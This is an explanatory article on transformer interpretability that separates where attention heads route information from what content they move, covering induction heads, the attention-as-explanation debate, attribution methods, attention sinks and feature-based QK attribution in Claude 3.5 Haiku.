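# Why explanations of transformers must separate where information flows from what flows

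## How an attention head moves information

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how such a network gets from input to output by examining its weights and the values it computes. Much of their work on transformers concerns attention heads, because only they carry information from one token's position to another's. A head's contribution depends on how much weight it gives each position it can read and on the vector it would bring from there. An explanation can get one of these right and leave out the other.

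In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the operation of an attention head as an equation with separate factors for where information flows and what flows. They worked mostly on attention-only toy models with one or two layers. They acknowledged that much of the mathematics was already explicit or implicit in earlier papers. Their contribution was to use it to interpret a network's weights.

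### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. Each position then has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A standard layer contains an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the attention block, several heads work in parallel, each reading from the current and earlier positions and adding a vector to the current one. The MLP applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability for that token.

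Since every block adds its output to what is already there, the stream at any depth is a sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll it into the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written:

$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

A vector that a head adds to the residual stream in layer 2 is still present in layer 20 unless a later component cancels it. The outputs of the heads within a block also add together. Standard code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own output matrix and summing, so it makes sense to ask what a single head did.

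MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they are harder to analyse than attention heads because their nonlinearity prevents the algebra that works for heads. They move no information between positions, but they change the vectors that later heads receive as input. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters a block. The equations below omit this step because, apart from one scaling factor per vector, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

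### The attention equation

Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at position $j$ when a head reads it. The head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. They always act in pairs, so it is convenient to multiply them out: $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The vector that the head adds at position $i$ is then

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_{OV} \, x_j$$

and the weights come from

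$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j (s_{ij}), \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK} \, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score for positions $i$ and $j$. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives position $i$ positive weights that sum to one, called its attention pattern. The limit $j \le i$ applies to models that generate text from left to right, where a head cannot attend to later positions. The constant $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from getting too large. Elhage and colleagues leave that factor out. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) keeps it but writes vectors as rows, so the matrices go to the right of the vectors.

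Suppose a head at position 3 has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for positions 1, 2 and 3. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the head writes mostly what it reads from position 1. If the score for position 2 rises to 3, the weights become 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. Position 1 loses almost half its weight even though its own score stays the same. The vectors $W_{OV} x_1$, $W_{OV} x_2$ and $W_{OV} x_3$ do not change.

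Routing means the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which set how much a head reads from each position. Content means the vector $W_{OV} x_j$, which is what the head would move from position $j$ if it attended only to that position. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which sets the routing. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which turns what the head reads into what it writes. "Routing" has an unrelated meaning in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the MLP block with several alternative blocks called experts. There it means choosing an expert for a token, which moves no information between positions.

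$W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are separate parameters, so training can alter one without changing the other. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this separation with a thought experiment in which a model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses those patterns instead of computing new ones. With the patterns frozen, the logits of an attention-only model become a linear function of the input tokens, so all of a head's nonlinearity is in its routing. A model with MLP blocks remains nonlinear when its attention patterns are frozen, but its heads become linear.

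The split between the matrices also causes errors in the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This is because the current word, "in" or "at", affects how strongly the head attends to "keep", but the content the head moves depends on "keep" alone and so supports both "mind" and "bay" after either preposition. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

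Even when routing and content use separate parameters, they are not independent in a given run, because both depend on $x_j$. If an earlier layer changes the stream at position $j$, it may change both that position's score and the vector the head would take from it. In some architectures, the parameters also overlap. As *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes, multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design in the DeepSeek-V2 and V3 models, computes keys and values from one shared compressed vector, so changing the compression weights affects both circuits.

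Many models also use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle proportional to position, so that the score depends on the distance between $i$ and $j$ as well as on the two vectors. The content does not depend on that distance. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) proposed rotating the values too, and they note that DeepSeek-V4 does the same, so content now varies with distance in some models.

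### How heads combine

A head in an early layer writes into the residual stream, and a head in a later layer reads from that stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues named the resulting interactions after the matrix involved. In Q-composition, the early head's output enters the later head's query, at the position that receives information. In K-composition, it enters the key, at a position the later head might read from. Both change the attention scores, and so where the later head moves information from. In V-composition, the early head's output enters the value and changes what information the later head moves.

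In V-composition, if the attention patterns are held fixed, the two heads act as one "virtual" head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is $W_{OV}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$, where the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the early head and the later one. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information from two tokens back. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head, because the early head's output has to pass through the later head's softmax. In both, a vector that the early head moved as content helps determine where the later head attends.

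One can estimate composition from the weights without running the model. For K-composition, the measure is the size of the product $W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ relative to the sizes of the two matrices. This ratio is large when the later head's keys read from the directions that the early head writes to. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues first reported only one substantial kind of composition, K-composition with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in the library they had used to make the diagram of these results. The corrected diagram still shows that composition but also shows more, including two heads that also use the output of an early head attending to the last several tokens.

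### The induction head

The best-studied case of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence by repeating what came next last time. Take a text that contains "green lantern" and, much later, "green" again, and suppose each word is one token. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it. At "lantern" it reads "green" and writes a vector that labels the position as following "green". Writing $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, the stream there is now roughly

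$$x_j \approx e_j + W_{OV}^{1} \, e_{j-1}$$

A later head at the second "green", position $i$, computes its scores from this sum. If the query comes from the token's own embedding, the score before scaling is

$$e_i^\top W_{QK}^{2} \, e_j \; + \; e_i^\top W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1} \, e_{j-1}$$

The second term is the K-composition. When training has shaped the product $W_{QK}^{2} W_{OV}^{1}$ to make this term large for identical tokens, the score is high wherever the preceding token matches the current one. The head therefore attends to "lantern" because of the word before it. The head's OV circuit then copies "lantern" by turning its vector into one that raises the logit of "lantern", and the model predicts the word.

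Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by two properties, tested on a repeated sequence of random tokens so that ordinary word statistics cannot help. In "prefix matching", the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In "copying", its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Prefix matching is a fact about routing and copying a fact about content, and a head can have either without the other. (The match can also be looser than identity, as with heads that respond to rhyme or meaning.)

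Surveys of large models often test only where heads attend. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) scores each head by the average attention it pays to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, about 3% score 0.3 or higher, and some reach 0.98. The paper leaves copying out of the score because many less relevant heads also copy. That is reasonable for a screening test, but the 3% counts heads that attend in the right places, whether or not they copy.

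*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence-prediction task. A model of 3 billion parameters did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect on any of the models. These results show that induction heads matter for this task, but not whether the task needed their routing or their content, because zeroing a head's output removes both.

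Some evidence suggests that the dependence on previous-token heads also holds outside toy models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of removing eight or nine previous-token heads from three pretrained models of modest size. In Pythia 1B, accuracy on repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero, whereas removing a matched random set of heads left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, it fell from 1.00% to zero. In OLMoE 1B-7B, it fell from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads also lowered it to 1.30%, so most of that drop may not be specific to previous-token heads. This support is modest because accuracy was low in all three models before any heads were removed.

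How heads combine depends on what information is available at each position. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens and can read the text on both sides. Every masked position starts with the same embedding, so that embedding cannot supply a useful query. In these models, a first-layer head writes the neighbouring token into both the masked position and the matching position elsewhere, and a later head compares the two, using Q- and K-composition together. When Catruna and Radoi split the attention score into its parts, this combined term contributed between 2.7 and 8.3, and every other term less than 2.4. The OV circuit copied imperfectly. In the head they examined over the full vocabulary, attending to a token boosted that same token more than any other for only about one token in five.

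### Features, probes and activation patching

A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents something a person can name, such as the French language or a refusal to help. If $\phi$ is that direction, the projection $\phi^\top x$ measures how strongly the feature is present at a position. This idea relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure that both predicts a concept and affects the model's behaviour accordingly. They also caution that even if one direction makes a model refuse more or less often, the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

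A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations. They run the model on labelled examples, record the activations at some layer and position, fit the classifier (often a single direction and a threshold) and test it on new examples. A successful probe shows that the property is present in a readable form, but not that the model uses it, and a failed probe does not show that the property is absent. Catruna and Radoi used a probe that predicts a number to test whether the stream at one position holds the fraction of tokens masked in the whole text. The probe explained none of the variance at the embeddings and 82 to 91% after the first attention layer. Their models have no MLP blocks and a single token does not carry this information, so heads must have brought it from other positions, but the probe does not show which heads did so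 or how.

Activation patching tests for use. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, saves an internal value from the first run, inserts it at the same place in the second run and lets the rest of the computation go on as normal. If $M$ is some measure of the output, a common summary of the result is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{second}}}{M_{\text{first}} - M_{\text{second}}}$$

A value near one means the inserted activation accounts for most of the difference between the runs, and a value near zero means it accounts for little. The ratio can also fall outside that range, or become unstable when the two runs hardly differ. Catruna and Radoi followed their probe with such a test. They ran each model on a heavily masked text, took the component of the stream that encodes the masked fraction, and inserted it into a run on a lightly masked text. This made predictions less certain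 in all six models, closing between 13 and 88% of the gap between the runs, with a mean of about 40%. A change of equal size in a random direction had little effect.

The conclusion an experimenter can draw depends on which activation they replace. Replacing a head's whole output carries over both its routing and its content. Path patching limits the replacement to chosen connections between components. Pattern patching replaces only a head's attention pattern and leaves its values unchanged, so any change in the output comes from routing.

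## What an attention weight leaves out

Attention weights show only where information flows from, but a model's output also depends on what that information is. Attention attribution explains an output by these weights, which are easy to display as a heatmap over the text. If a model that rates film reviews puts most of its weight on the word "waste", this method would attribute the negative rating to that word without accounting for the information the model took from it.

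Suppose a head has scores of 2, 0 and 0 for three positions, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the head attended to only one of these positions, the content there would change the logit of some word by 0.1, 3 or −1, respectively. Each position's contribution to the logit is its weight times this change.

| Position | Score | Weight | Effect at full attention | Contribution |
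|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.11 |

In total, the head raises the logit by about 0.29. A heatmap of the attention weights would highlight position 1, but position 2 contributes four times as much to the logit, and position 3 lowers the logit even though it has the same weight as position 2.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

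Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They worked mainly with bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and computes a vector, called the hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, which are the content, and a classifier reads the result.

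The first test compared the ranking of words by attention weight with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output would respond to a small change in each word if the attention weights stayed fixed. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on distinguishing hockey posts from baseball posts. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

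Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states and changed the weights. For one negative review, randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the weights they found shifted attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words signal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

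Like pattern patching, these experiments change routing but not content. If every position held the same vector $v$, the weighted average would be $v$ whatever the weights, because they sum to one. A bidirectional LSTM comes closer to this case than a network that treats words separately, since each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing played a role.

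Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed positions instead. They set one attention weight to zero in a trained text classifier, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. If the removed position had weight $a$ and content $v$, and the layer's original output was $o$, the output changes by

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - v)$$

Removing a heavily weighted position has little effect if its content is close to the layer's existing output. In classifiers that attend to the sentences of a document, roughly 8 to 12% of test documents, depending on the dataset, changed class when the most heavily weighted sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84 to 90%, neither removal changed the class.

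Serrano and Smith also removed positions one at a time, following different rankings, until the predicted class changed. One ranking used the attention weights, and another used the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. That gradient measures how strongly the vector at a position would push the decision, so the test in effect compared a ranking by routing with a ranking by content. In all 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Multiplying gradient by weight often did slightly better still. In models without that mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

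Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace searched for weights separately for each text. A trained component computes the weights in the model, so the search may find weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation of a prediction does not make the first one false. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged both possibilities among their paper's limitations.

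Wiegreffe and Pinter began by training models with equal weights on every word. On one news task, this lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news tasks, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention mattered there.

Next they trained complete models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. The models succeeded, although their attention patterns differed less from the originals than the patterns Jain and Wallace had found by search. To compare the original and adversarial weights, they gave each set to a simple network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the adversarial ones and 0.404 with equal weights. On film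 reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, but on a task about types of anaemia the two scores were almost identical.

The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even though a model can reach the same predictions with different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention may give a plausible explanation, one that makes sense to a person, without giving a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. The three papers in this dispute tested small classifiers, mostly recurrent ones, and no transformers. For transformers, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and interventions to test them.

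### Weighting by the size of the content

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, brought content back into the measure. In place of the weight $A_{ij}$, they used the length, or norm, of the vector that the head actually moves:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\, \lVert W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment, and that changing this attention hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from the separator are small. Across heads and positions, the attention weight on the separator and the norm of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so small vectors tended to offset large weights. For ordinary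 words the correlation was −0.06.

In BERT, the content vectors of common words have smaller norms than those of rare words. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its norm was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words through its OV circuits rather than by attending to them less.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested weights and norms in a translation model against human annotations of which German word corresponds to which English one. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights and 25.0% using norms. A standard alignment program had an error rate of 28.4%, and a better one 21.0%.

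A norm measures how much is moved but not in which direction. In the three-position example, the norms are 0.08, 0.32 and 0.11 if the contents have no other components. Position 2 correctly has the largest norm, but the norms do not show that position 3 opposes it. Two large vectors can cancel if they point in opposite directions, and some heads attend strongly to a name and write a vector that lowers that name's logit. A norm also does not show what a vector represents, since vectors encoding "plural" and "French" can have the same length.

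Ferrando and colleagues describe another approach, which measures how close each weighted vector is to the head's total output. This accounts for direction, but only relative to that total, which may itself point away from the final answer. The norm idea is still used, and information-flow routes, a later method for tracing connections through a whole model, build on it.

### Following attention through the layers

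Kobayashi and colleagues measured contributions within one layer. In later layers there is a further difficulty, because a position no longer holds just its own token. A head that attends to "cabinets" in layer 6 may be reading information about "key" that an earlier head left there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace such weights back to the input. They average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent what stays in the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

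$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices, which adds up all paths from an input token to a final position. It first halves each attention weight between different positions to account for the residual connection. If position 5 gives position 3 a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and position 3 gives position 1 a weight of 0.8 in layer 1, that path adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

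Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. In the last layer, raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. A variant called attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow, reached 0.70. They also tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on sentiment, comparing the last-layer results with input gradients. The gain there was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

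Rollout accounts for the mixing between layers but leaves out content. Its derivation treats a head's output as the weighted average of the vectors it reads, which amounts to setting every $W_{OV}$ to the identity matrix. For two heads in V-composition, rollout keeps the product of their attention patterns and drops the product of their OV matrices. It also mixes attention equally with $I$, which assumes that attention always adds as much as the residual stream already holds.

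*Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result of rollout as a summary of attention, not as an exact account of how the model's internal vectors change. Rollout also gives the same map for every output, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. If a picture contains both a cat and a dog, the map is the same for either label. Some researchers replace the raw weights in rollout with norm-based contributions, which account for the size of the content but not its direction.

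### Measuring the effect on the output

To find out whether a contribution supports a particular answer, a method has to involve that answer. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, did this with gradients. They scale all the attention weights in a layer from zero up to their actual values, and at each step compute how sensitive the output $F$ is to each weight. The attribution of a connection is its weight times the average sensitivity:

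$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_{ij}} \, d\alpha$$

In practice they replace the integral with an average over 20 steps. The attention equation shows why this includes content. A small increase in $A_{ij}$ adds a little of $W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the head's output, so the sensitivity equals $g_i^\top W_{OV}\, x_j$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of $F$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$. Averaging $g_i$ over the steps gives

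$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij} = A_{ij}\; \bar{g}_i^{\,\top} W_{OV}\, x_j$$

This is the weight multiplied by the signed effect of the content on the output. In the three-position example, where that effect is linear, the product exactly matches the contributions in the table: 0.08, 0.32 and −0.11.

Hao and colleagues applied the method to versions of BERT trained for specific classification tasks. In one head, connections to the separator had large weights but small attributions. To check the scores more broadly, they removed the heads with the lowest attributions first. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model still reached about 60% accuracy with only 10% of its heads, compared with about 40% when an earlier gradient-based method ranked the heads. They also extracted the word patterns with the highest attributions and inserted them into other inputs. One pattern cut accuracy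 on sentence pairs labelled as entailment from 82.87% to 0.8%.

The attribution is a single product, so a small value can come from a low weight or from content that does not affect the answer. It also does not explain why the QK circuit produced those weights. The scaling passes through weights that sum to less than one, which a softmax never produces. In a real run, more weight on one position means less on the others, and this matters most for attention sinks.

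### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a position that draws a large share of the attention from many other positions regardless of the text. In models that generate text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that researchers have observed sinks in transformers of all sizes, and that many proposed explanations are based on the softmax. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no position holds anything useful for the head. If the head puts most of its weight on a position with very small content, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this a no-op, short for "no operation".

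A change to the softmax supports this account. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a version that adds one to the denominator so that the weights can sum to less than one. This change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, proved how small the sink's content has to be. Suppose a position receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output has norm at most $\delta$, and no position's content has norm above $V$. Then the norm of the sink's content is at most

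$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With 95% of the weight on the sink, an output norm of at most 0.1 and $V = 1$, the bound is about 0.16.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the value vectors of five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The sink's vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head and pointed slightly away from them. In one large group of heads, the sink still most often made the largest contribution (weight times value), because its weight more than made up for its small value. Calling attention to the sink a "no-op" in these heads is therefore at best an approximation.

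Even a sink with no content at all affects the output. If the sink is at position $s$ and its content is zero, one can rewrite the head's output, as *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) does, as

$$h_i = (1 - A_{is}) \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_{ij}$ are the weights on the other positions, rescaled to sum to one. The factor $1 - A_{is}$ works like a volume control for everything else the head reads. Position 1 in the three-position example is close to being a sink. Setting its content to zero lowers the output only from 0.29 to 0.21. Preventing the head from attending to it gives the other two positions weights of 0.5 each and raises the output to 1.0. A norm or a gradient attribution would rate position 1 as unimportant, which is correct for its content and wrong for its routing.

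Fesser and colleagues found the same asymmetry in vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches. For one type of sink, setting the value to zero made little difference to the final patch representations, but removing the attention to it disrupted them. A second type, found mostly in deeper layers, has values of ordinary size and adds nearly the same vector to every position that attends to it, which they call broadcasting. Both types look like the same bright stripe in an attention map, so one has to examine the values to tell them apart. It is not yet clear how common broadcasting sinks are in language models, where most measurements have found small values.

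### A lookup that the attention maps do not show

An attention map can also fail to show a computation that the model does perform. A 2026 blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a small transformer that receives a row of bits and an address and must output the bit at that address. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time, so the model almost always reads the correct bit.

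When the row was short, the attention maps showed how the model found the addressed cell. One layer collected the address, and the next attended sharply to that cell. With a longer row, the model still gave the right answers, but for most addresses the final position put little extra weight on the correct cell. The post's author guessed first that one layer refined the lookup, and then that each head handled its own share of the addresses, but the data contradicted both guesses.

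Activation patching did recover the path. The author ran the model on an input with the addressed bit flipped and restored the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time. The places where this brought back the original answer traced the bit from its cell towards the output position across the layers. The post gives two reasons why the maps missed it: a head can carry a lot of information from a position it gives little weight, and the work can be spread over many heads and layers. Patching the whole residual stream cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it replaces everything at a position, regardless of which heads wrote it.

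## Explaining where a head looks and what it copies

To find out what a head copies and why it attends where it does, researchers analyse its two circuits separately. For the OV circuit, they calculate what the head would write if it attended to a given token. For the QK circuit, they break the attention score for a pair of positions into parts that a person can name.

### What a head would copy

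For a head in the first layer, the OV circuit amounts to a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If $W_E$ is the matrix of token embeddings and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, the table is

$$M = W_U \, W_{OV} \, W_E$$

The entry in row $v$ and column $t$ is how much the head would change the logit of token $v$ if it attended only to token $t$. A head that copies has large positive entries on the diagonal, where $v$ and $t$ are the same token.

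With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarize it. One way is to compute its eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means some weighted combination of tokens raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues used this test to classify 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying. The test is not conclusive, because the eigenvalues can all be positive even when some tokens lower their own logits.

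Heads in later layers read a stream that earlier layers have changed, so a table built from embeddings describes them less well. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a more direct test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied indirect object identification (IOI), the task of continuing texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Three late heads, which they call name mover heads, attend from the last word to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59.

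To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. They then applied the final layer normalisation and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass this check. All three name mover heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

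The copy score measures only what the head copies, because the calculation assumes full attention to the name. The score is approximate because the head actually reads a residual stream that several more layers have added to.

Two other heads attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these "negative name movers" had a copy score of 98%, against 12% for an average head.

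### Breaking a score into pairs of features

A copy score does not explain why a name mover attends to "Mary" and not to "John". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues addressed this kind of question in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) with QK attribution, which expresses an attention score as a sum over pairs of features. They developed it at Anthropic to add the causes of attention to attribution graphs. A few earlier papers had used the same expansion.

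The method needs a way to write the residual stream as a sum of features. Researchers usually get one by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates each vector with a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let $\phi_a$ be the direction of feature $a$ and $z_{ia}$ its strength at position $i$. Then

$$x_i = \sum_a z_{ia}\, \phi_a + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias vector and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error, the part of the stream that the features miss. Substituting this for both $x_i$ and $x_j$ and multiplying out gives

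$$
\begin{aligned}
x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = {} & \sum_{a,c} z_{ia}\, z_{jc}\; \phi_a^\top W_{QK}\, \phi_c \\
& + \sum_a z_{ia}\; \phi_a^\top W_{QK}\, b \; + \; \sum_c z_{jc}\; b^\top W_{QK}\, \phi_c \; + \; b^\top W_{QK}\, b \\
& + \text{terms containing } \varepsilon_i \text{ or } \varepsilon_j
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ gives the attention score. The expansion is exact because the error terms include everything the features miss. If the error terms are large, the named features explain little of the score.

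Each term in the first line pairs a feature at the reading position with a feature at the position it might read from. The factor $\phi_a^\top W_{QK}\, \phi_c$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text, while the strengths $z_{ia}$ and $z_{jc}$ come from the run. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the fixed factor as a potential that a given text may or may not activate. If the factor is 4 for some pair of features and their strengths are 2 and 3, the pair contributes 24 to the product, or $24/\sqrt{64} = 3$ to the score of a head with $d_{\text{head}} = 64$.

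Some terms can be large without affecting where the head attends. In the second line, the first and last terms do not depend on $j$, so they raise or lower every position's score equally and the softmax cancels them. In models with rotary encodings or layer normalisation, however, these terms vary somewhat between positions. The middle term affects where the head attends because it measures how strongly the head favours a key feature regardless of the query.

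Several pairs of query and key features often contribute to a head's attention at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a query feature for "Mary" interacted with a key feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak, so each pair independently increased the heads' attention to "Sue".

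The same approach works for the OV circuit. If $u$ is the direction of a later feature, or of a token's logit, then position $j$ contributes

$$A_{ij} \sum_c z_{jc}\; u^\top W_{OV}\, \phi_c$$

plus bias and error terms. Here the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is taken as given. The QK attribution explains the score behind that weight, and the OV attribution explains what the head does with it.

### Four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

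*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) applied both attributions to individual heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. HeadVis is an interactive tool that displays a head's attention across many texts and uses a dictionary of 10 million features to calculate the attributions for any pair of positions.

One head behaves like an induction head that matches sounds instead of tokens. In a poem with a line ending in "dream" and a later line ending in "gleam", it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Literal induction cannot explain this, because "gleam" had not appeared before. The leading QK term pairs a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The leading OV term pairs a feature for a line break with one that makes the model output a line break, exactly as in literal copying. The head is therefore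 fuzzy only in where it attends. Tests that screen for induction heads by looking for attention to the token after an earlier exact match, like the one applied to Llama-3-8B, can miss such heads.

Earlier work had linked a second head to multiple-choice questions. When Claude answers one, features for a correct answer are active at the right option, and certain heads attend to them. Kamath and colleagues tested this by changing only the key side. They weakened those features at the right option and added them at a wrong one, and the model's answer changed. Luger and colleagues then studied this answer-selection head in ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most.

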